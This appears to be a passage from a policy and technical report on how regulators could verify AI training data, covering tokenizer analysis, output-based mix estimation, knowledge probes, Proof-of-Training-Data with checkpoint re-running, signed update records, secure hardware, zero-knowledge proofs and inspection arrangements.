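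However, these figures describe the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Meta reported that books made up 4.5 percent of the training data for its first LLaMA model, but Hayase and colleagues estimate that they made up 23.1 percent of the data for its tokenizer. Llama 3 took its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's tokenizer, so those merges reflect OpenAI's choices. A developer trying to evade a rule could also copy another company's merges, or build a tokenizer from permitted text and train the model on something else. The method is most useful against a careless developer. If a company claims to have trained a model from scratch only on legal contracts, but its tokenizer is full of Python merges, the regulator has good reason to question the claim.

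### Estimating the mix from the model's output

The text a model writes gives more direct evidence of its own training data. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, prompt a model with neutral text, sort what it writes into domains with a classifier and correct for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose the classifier labels 90 percent of code as code but also labels 20 percent of scientific papers as code. If it labels 34 percent of the output as code, the true share x satisfies

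0.9x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.34

so x is 20 percent. An inspector needs only the model's output for this, not its weights.

The estimates are good when there are few categories. With six broad domains, they matched 79 to 95 percent of the documented training mix. That fell to 62 to 66 percent with 17 domains, and to 30 percent for a coding model trained on 87 programming languages. The inspector also has to list the possible domains in advance, so the method can't detect one left off the list. In *Deep Ignorance*, the more selective biology filter removed less than 1 percent of the pretraining documents, a share too small for LLMSurgeon to measure reliably.

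### Asking what the model knows

For a subject that small, an inspector can test the model's knowledge directly. Talkie-1930's answers about the Second World War, for example, revealed that its training data included material from after its cutoff. Such tests, called knowledge probes, can be simple questions, but an inspector who can see the model's probabilities can also measure its loss on statements about the excluded period or subject. Luo and colleagues, who developed TypewriterLM, found that the loss of models trained on old text rises for events after their cutoff, while a modern model's loss stays fairly flat.

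Liu (2026) ran the most careful test of such probes on *Lüshi-1840*, a model of Classical Chinese trained on 12,262 books meant to date from before 1840. Liu measured its loss on year-by-year histories, relative to the loss of a modern model. This relative loss was 38 percent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Other modern models showed almost no rise. Liu then trained two smaller models, one with court records and books from later reigns added to its corpus. The added texts amounted to only 2.7 percent of the original text, but they cut the rise from 33 to 16 percent. The two models' results began to differ for events in the 1820s, the decade in which the added records start.

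None of the probes exposed smaller amounts of later text. Liu searched the main model's corpus and found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840, about 0.05 percent of the text, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924. The hidden virology papers in the earlier example would be an even smaller share, at 0.02 percent of a corpus, although a probe aimed at their exact contents might work better.

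A probe also has to test knowledge that the excluded text would teach. Liu tested whether his models could match historical people to their courtesy names, the formal names that educated adults used. For people born after 1840, the models trained with and without the later records both scored 34 percent, because court records seldom mention courtesy names. An inspector who relied on that probe would have missed millions of characters of excluded text.

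A wrong answer is weak evidence that a subject was absent from the data, because the model may have trouble with the wording, or the developer may have trained it to refuse or to suppress what it knows. An inspector with the weights can partly check for suppression by training the model briefly on harmless text and asking again. In *Deep Ignorance*, this undid circuit breaking, a suppression method, but didn't restore knowledge that had been filtered out of the training data.

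A right answer doesn't prove a violation either, because the model may have worked the fact out from permitted text or learned it from another model's answers. A regulator could avoid the question of where the knowledge came from by setting a maximum score on the probe. But that would be a limit on what the model can do, and the regulator could enforce it only after the model has been trained.

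## Checking the training run itself

A finished model provides only weak evidence of the data it was trained on, but a developer can provide much better evidence by keeping records during training. An inspector can use these records to repeat parts of the training and check that the declared data produces the parameters the developer saved. Researchers have demonstrated this on models with up to about 2 billion parameters. The method detects large deceptions much better than small ones, so it is better suited to enforcing a cap on data volume than a filter for one subject.

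### Hashes and commitments

These methods depend on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A developer that publishes the hash of its corpus before training has therefore committed to that corpus without revealing it. If the developer later shows an inspector a different corpus, the hashes won't match.

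With a single hash for the whole corpus, an inspector would need all the data to check any of it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To prove that a document belongs to a corpus of a billion documents, the developer only has to show that document and about 30 hashes.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a simple way to use hashes, in which the developer signs a statement that identifies the dataset, training code and settings, and ties it to the hash of the finished model. Anyone who downloads the model can check that the statement belongs to that exact file and that nobody has edited the statement. But these checks don't show whether the statement was true when the developer signed it.

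### Proof-of-Training-Data

A government could test a developer's declaration by training the model again on the declared data and comparing the results, but doing this for every model would take as much compute as all the developers have combined. Tiny variations in how chips calculate also mean that the two runs never end with exactly the same parameters, even when the declaration is honest.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method that needs less compute, Proof-of-Training-Data. It builds on proof-of-learning, which other researchers introduced in 2021 to let developers prove that a model was their own work. Proof-of-learning only has to defeat cheats who use less compute than the real training run took. Proof-of-Training-Data has to be harder to fool, because a company that wants to hide its data might be willing to use more.

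The method starts before training. A model normally begins with random parameters and goes through its data in random order, and a computer generates both from a number called a seed. Choi and colleagues have the developer calculate the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins strings, and r is a random number the developer picks so that it can run more than one experiment on the same data. If the developer later swaps even one document in the declared corpus, the seed changes, and the starting parameters and data order change with it. The records of the real run no longer match the declared data. The seed also prevents the developer from choosing starting parameters close to the finished model, or ordering the documents to push the model towards a chosen result.

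During training, the developer saves copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. The checkpoints, data, training code and settings together form a transcript. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The run therefore had 18 segments and used about 8.8 billion tokens. A regulator can also use the token count from a transcript to enforce a cap on training data.

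The inspector first checks that the seed matches the data, that the starting parameters match the seed and that the last checkpoint is the finished model. The next check uses the fact that a model briefly remembers text it has just trained on. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the researchers measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

The seed sets aside the held-out documents, which the developer doesn't train on. M is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then gradually falls. The inspector picks 1 percent of the documents in each segment and checks whether M jumped at the right checkpoint for each one. If the declared order were false, each document would have an even chance of a jump above the median for the whole corpus, and at least 70 of 100 documents would exceed that median by luck only about once in 25,000 tries.

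This test is more sensitive than membership inference on a finished model because the inspector can compare the checkpoints just before and just after the model trained on the text. It can also show roughly how much declared data the developer skipped. For example, if 10 percent of held-out documents score below some threshold but only 1 percent of declared documents do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the declared documents.

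The inspector also measures how much the parameters changed in each segment. A developer might join the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide the data used in between. This usually causes an abnormally large change at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memory of documents from before the join. The developer could smooth out the change by inserting checkpoints that average the two runs, but these fail the memory test because training didn't produce them.

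Finally, the inspector re-runs every suspicious segment and some chosen at random. For each one, the inspector loads the checkpoint at the start of the segment, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The difference, divided by the distance the parameters moved during the segment, should be small but won't be zero.

*SciCheck* (2026) uses a similar check with an extra safeguard. The developer commits to its checkpoints in a Merkle tree before a public source of randomness selects the segments that the inspector will re-run, so the developer can't know in advance which segments will be checked. After the draw, it can delete the other checkpoints, which saves a lot of storage for large models. A checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 of them would fill 140 terabytes. The real total would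 be several times larger, because re-running a segment also requires data that the training program keeps about each parameter.

### Costs and small additions

Choi and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and three Pythia models (70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters). The memory effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training. The estimate of skipped data didn't work well for the smallest model.

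The inspector needs about 1.3 percent as much compute for the new tests as the developer used for training, because the tests require four loss calculations per sampled document and each takes about a third as much compute as training on that document. This excludes re-running segments of the training, which takes about as much compute as the original training of those segments. The developer has to hash its data, fix the random seed and save checkpoints, though many developers already save them.

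The memory test can't find undeclared documents, because the inspector doesn't know what to test for. When the researchers secretly added 5 percent computer code to one GPT-2 segment, the test showed nothing unusual. But the parameters changed more than in neighbouring segments, and re-running the segment revealed the addition. Re-running also revealed an addition of about 3 percent to a segment of the smallest Pythia model. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest addition to a few segments, and that a developer might hide an addition by dropping an equal amount of declared data.

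If nothing marks a segment as suspicious, the inspector has to find it by luck. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer altered 10 of them. The chance that a random segment is honest is 99 percent, so the chance that re-running 10 segments catches at least one altered segment is about

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

Re-running 100 segments raises this to about 65 percent. The table assumes that re-running an altered segment always exposes it.

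| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Re-run 1 percent | Re-run 10 percent | Re-run 26 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 percent | 10 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 | 10 percent | 65 percent | 95 percent |
| 100 | 65 percent | over 99.9 percent | over 99.9 percent |

These odds are good enough to enforce a cap. A developer that declares 1.5 trillion tokens but trains on 15 trillion has to hide nine tokens for every one it declares. If it spreads the hidden tokens over the whole run, it misreports every segment, and re-running any one of them reveals the problem. If it puts them in a few segments, the parameters will probably change much more in those segments than they should.

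Re-running segments is much less likely to catch a breach of a subject filter. Take the earlier example of 300 million hidden tokens of virology papers in a run of 1.5 trillion, and suppose the run has 1,000 segments. If all the papers are in one segment, an inspector who re-runs 10 percent of the segments has only a 10 percent chance of including it, though unusual movement might reveal it. If the developer spreads the papers over 100 segments, the inspector is far more likely to pick an altered one, but the papers make up only 0.2 percent of that segment. That is much less than the smallest addition Choi and colleagues tested, and chip noise might hide the difference.

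In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to close this gap by recording every update to the parameters instead of saving occasional checkpoints. A program running beside the training takes a compact fingerprint of the parameters before and after each update, adds a hash of the data and signs the record. An undeclared update leaves a mismatch between one record and the next. To avoid the mismatch, the developer has to present the hidden update as a declared one. The program tries to catch this by replaying about 1 percent of updates, chosen at random.

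If each update uses 4 million tokens, the hidden virology papers would fill 75 updates. Replaying 1 percent of all updates would catch at least one of those updates about 53 percent of the time, and replaying 4 percent would do so about 95 percent of the time. Spreading the papers across more updates would make the developer easier to catch, as long as the replay is precise enough to detect the smaller change in each.

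On a model with 2.02 billion parameters, recording and replaying made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use 1.11 times as much memory. In tests, the method also caught additions that Choi and colleagues' memory test missed, but the comparison left out their main defence against additions, re-running segments. The main weakness is that the signing program runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume the developer can't alter or imitate it, but a well-funded company would have a strong reason to try.

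Reinforcement learning is another gap. Choi and colleagues calculate the seed from the data before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the model produces much of the data during training. Their method can handle several training stages if each dataset is large and the developer calculates a new seed for each one. Liu and Sharma's method doesn't need the data in advance, so it might also work for reinforcement learning, but their large tests covered only pretraining.

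### Property attestation, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Re-running requires the developer to show its data and parameters to the inspector. Several other methods are meant to prove claims about the data while keeping it secret.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) proposes ways for a developer to prove what share of its training records has some attribute, such as the share that describes women. The least demanding version infers the share from the finished model. The inspector trains 1,000 models on data with known shares, then trains a classifier to tell those models apart. This method worked perfectly on census data with no women or only women. But when the requirement was roughly half women and the inspector tolerated 5 percent false acceptances, the method accepted only 13 percent of the models that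 met the requirement.

A second version calculates the share from the data itself. The developer splits each number into two random-looking parts and sends them to separate servers. For example, if the servers count up to 99 and then start again from 0, the number 30 could be split into 85 and 45, which add up to 130 and therefore count as 30. Neither part alone reveals the original number. The servers jointly calculate the share and train the model without either one having access to the original data.

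This version makes no errors, but it took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic for small models that normally train in seconds. It also fails if the two servers' operators secretly combine their parts. Under a limit on breadth, a developer could use the method to prove that 90 percent of its documents were legal texts, but someone would first have to label each document correctly.

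Secure hardware is faster. Some chips can run a program in a protected area where the computer's owner can't read or change it. The chip can then sign a statement about which program ran and what it produced. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) trains models in such an area on an Intel processor. The signed statement links the hash of the data, the training settings and the finished model.

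Making the statement added at most 0.32 percent to the training time. The researchers measured this against training that already ran inside the protected area, so the figure leaves out any slowdown from using that area. Their largest model had 14.7 million parameters. They suggest using Nvidia's H100 chips, which have similar protection, to train larger models. An inspector has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone who extracted a chip's secret signing key could forge statements.

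A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct, and it doesn't reveal the secret numbers used. In principle, a developer could use one to show that every update followed from the committed data, but making the proof takes a lot of computation. In a comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the largest model with a proof of training itself had 10.1 million parameters. The system behind it, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove each update. At that speed, proving the 18,000 updates in Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months, before allowing for GPT-2 being about 12 times as big as Kaizen's model.

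Fine-tuning may be easier to check because developers often train only a small addition to the model. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim to prove each fine-tuning step in 17 to 31 seconds and to tie the proof to a committed dataset. Other researchers should confirm this before a regulator relies on it. Liu and Sharma also cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang that, judging by its title, claims zero-knowledge verification is possible for frontier AI training, so the size limits above may not last.

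Liang and colleagues reach 13 billion parameters by proving a finished model's loss on a given text instead. The developer commits to the model, the inspector chooses the text, and the developer proves the loss. The researchers estimate that a proof for a 512-token passage would take 131 seconds at that size, based on adding up separate measurements of the main parts of the calculation. Such a proof doesn't directly show which data trained the model, but it would let an inspector test for knowledge of an excluded subject without getting the parameters.

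| Method | What it proves | Whom one must trust | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Training-Data | The declared data roughly explains the checkpoints | The inspector, who gets the data and parameters | 1 billion parameters |
| Signed record of every update | The recorded updates followed the declared data and method | The signing program on the developer's machines | 2.02 billion |
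| Property attestation with two servers | A certain share of the training records has an attribute | The servers' operators not to work together | Small classifiers |
| Secure hardware (Laminator) | A known program produced the model from data with a given hash | The chip maker | 14.7 million |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | Each update followed correctly from the committed data | Only the cryptography and its software | 10.1 million |
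| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | The finished model has a certain loss on chosen text | Only the cryptography and its software | 13 billion, by estimate |

### What a hash can't show

Even a perfect proof that a model was trained on data with a certain hash would not show the inspector what the data was about, because the hash of a cookbook looks just as random as the hash of a virology textbook. Someone has to examine the data and connect the result to the hash.

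In *ZKPROV* (2025), a designated authority approves a dataset, and the developer later proves that it used that dataset without revealing the contents. A regulator could act as the authority, but the proof would be only as good as the regulator's examination of the data. Duddu and colleagues note that Laminator, which uses secure hardware, can attest to any property that a programmer can measure in Python. A regulator could have its own subject filter run inside that hardware and get a signed statement of how many documents it flagged. The developer wouldn't have to hand over the corpus, but any documents the filter missed would remain in it.

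Even a complete and accurate list of the subjects in the training data isn't enough to establish what a model learns. A fondness for owls can pass from one model to another through lists of numbers, and a capable model might work out facts missing from its data. The regulator still has to test the model to find out whether the rule worked.

### Undeclared training

A transcript covers only the training between its first and last checkpoints, so a developer could have trained the model on other data before or after.

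If the model starts from scratch, the seed solves the first problem, because the inspector can use it to check the random starting parameters. But many developers start from an existing model, and the inspector then needs transcripts for that model and every model it came from, back to a random start. Open-weight models released before the rule probably won't have transcripts. A regulator could ban them as starting points, which would hurt small companies most, or accept them without any assurance about the data they were trained on.

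Later training is harder to rule out. Anyone can hash a model's published weights and compare the result with the last checkpoint, but if the model stays on the developer's servers, an inspector has to find out which version is running there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that individual chips could occasionally save a snapshot or hash of the parameters in their memory, ideally signed by the chip. It estimated in June 2025 that this was one to five years away.

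Choi and colleagues also point out that their method can't reveal an undeclared model. Accounting for chip use could expose a large undeclared run, but even a small gap leaves room for a lot of fine-tuning. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips and can account for 95 percent of their time in a 30-day month. The remaining 5 percent is 36,000 chip-hours. Each attempt to retrain the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on biology took 34 chip-hours, so the unexplained time would be enough for more than 1,000 such attempts.

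### Data under a false label

Re-running a segment of training tests whether a file produced the next checkpoint, whatever the file is called. If a developer labels virology papers as cookery, re-running the training on them still reproduces the checkpoint, and the transcript passes every check.

The inspector therefore has to look at the data as well, by sampling documents or searching them with a classifier. A transcript makes this search more useful, because the inspector knows that the documents are largely the ones the developer used. But the developer may have changed the text so that neither a reader nor a classifier would easily recognise its subject.

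An inspector could also ask each checkpoint the same questions about the excluded subject and see when the scores rise. If the model suddenly gets better at virology during a segment that supposedly contains recipes, the inspector should examine that segment closely. A small amount of mislabelled data might not change the scores noticeably, and ordinary science papers could also raise them.

### What inspectors would need

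An inspector using Proof-of-Training-Data needs access to the corpus, the training code, the settings and the checkpoints, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest running the inspection on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to outside networks. The developer could give the inspector only hashes at first and bring the matching data and parameters to the cluster when the inspector asks for them.

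The cluster would have to be large. Re-running 1 percent of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about as much compute as pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model, or more than three weeks on 1,000 H100 chips. The inspector also needs hardware that can closely reproduce the developer's results, which may be impossible if the developer uses chips of its own design. Choi and colleagues propose instead that the developer re-run the chosen segment itself and save checkpoints closer together. The inspector could then test those checkpoints and re-run a much shorter stretch.

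Such a site would need engineers who can get another company's training code to work and judge whether a mismatch comes from chip noise or fraud. It would also need subject experts to read suspicious documents, and security staff to keep the site from becoming the easiest place to steal a model. A regulator that hired only lawyers and auditors could check that the paperwork was complete, but it would be unable to tell whether the paperwork was true.

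In an agreement between countries, each side would also worry that the other was using inspections to spy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes re-running parts of training in a data centre that both sides trust. Several inspectors can check the same transcript, so each country could send its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends re-running randomly chosen segments and also testing every segment with methods that need little compute, because random re-running alone could easily miss a single place where a developer had joined two runs together.

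The countries would have to agree in advance on which runs to declare, how to draw the random segments, how much error to tolerate and what happens after a failed check. Secure hardware could reduce the need for visits, but a government might not accept a statement signed by a chip from a rival country. Choi and colleagues compare their method to the New START treaty, under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear launchers. Finding a country's secret models would require inspectors to monitor its data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors uranium enrichment.
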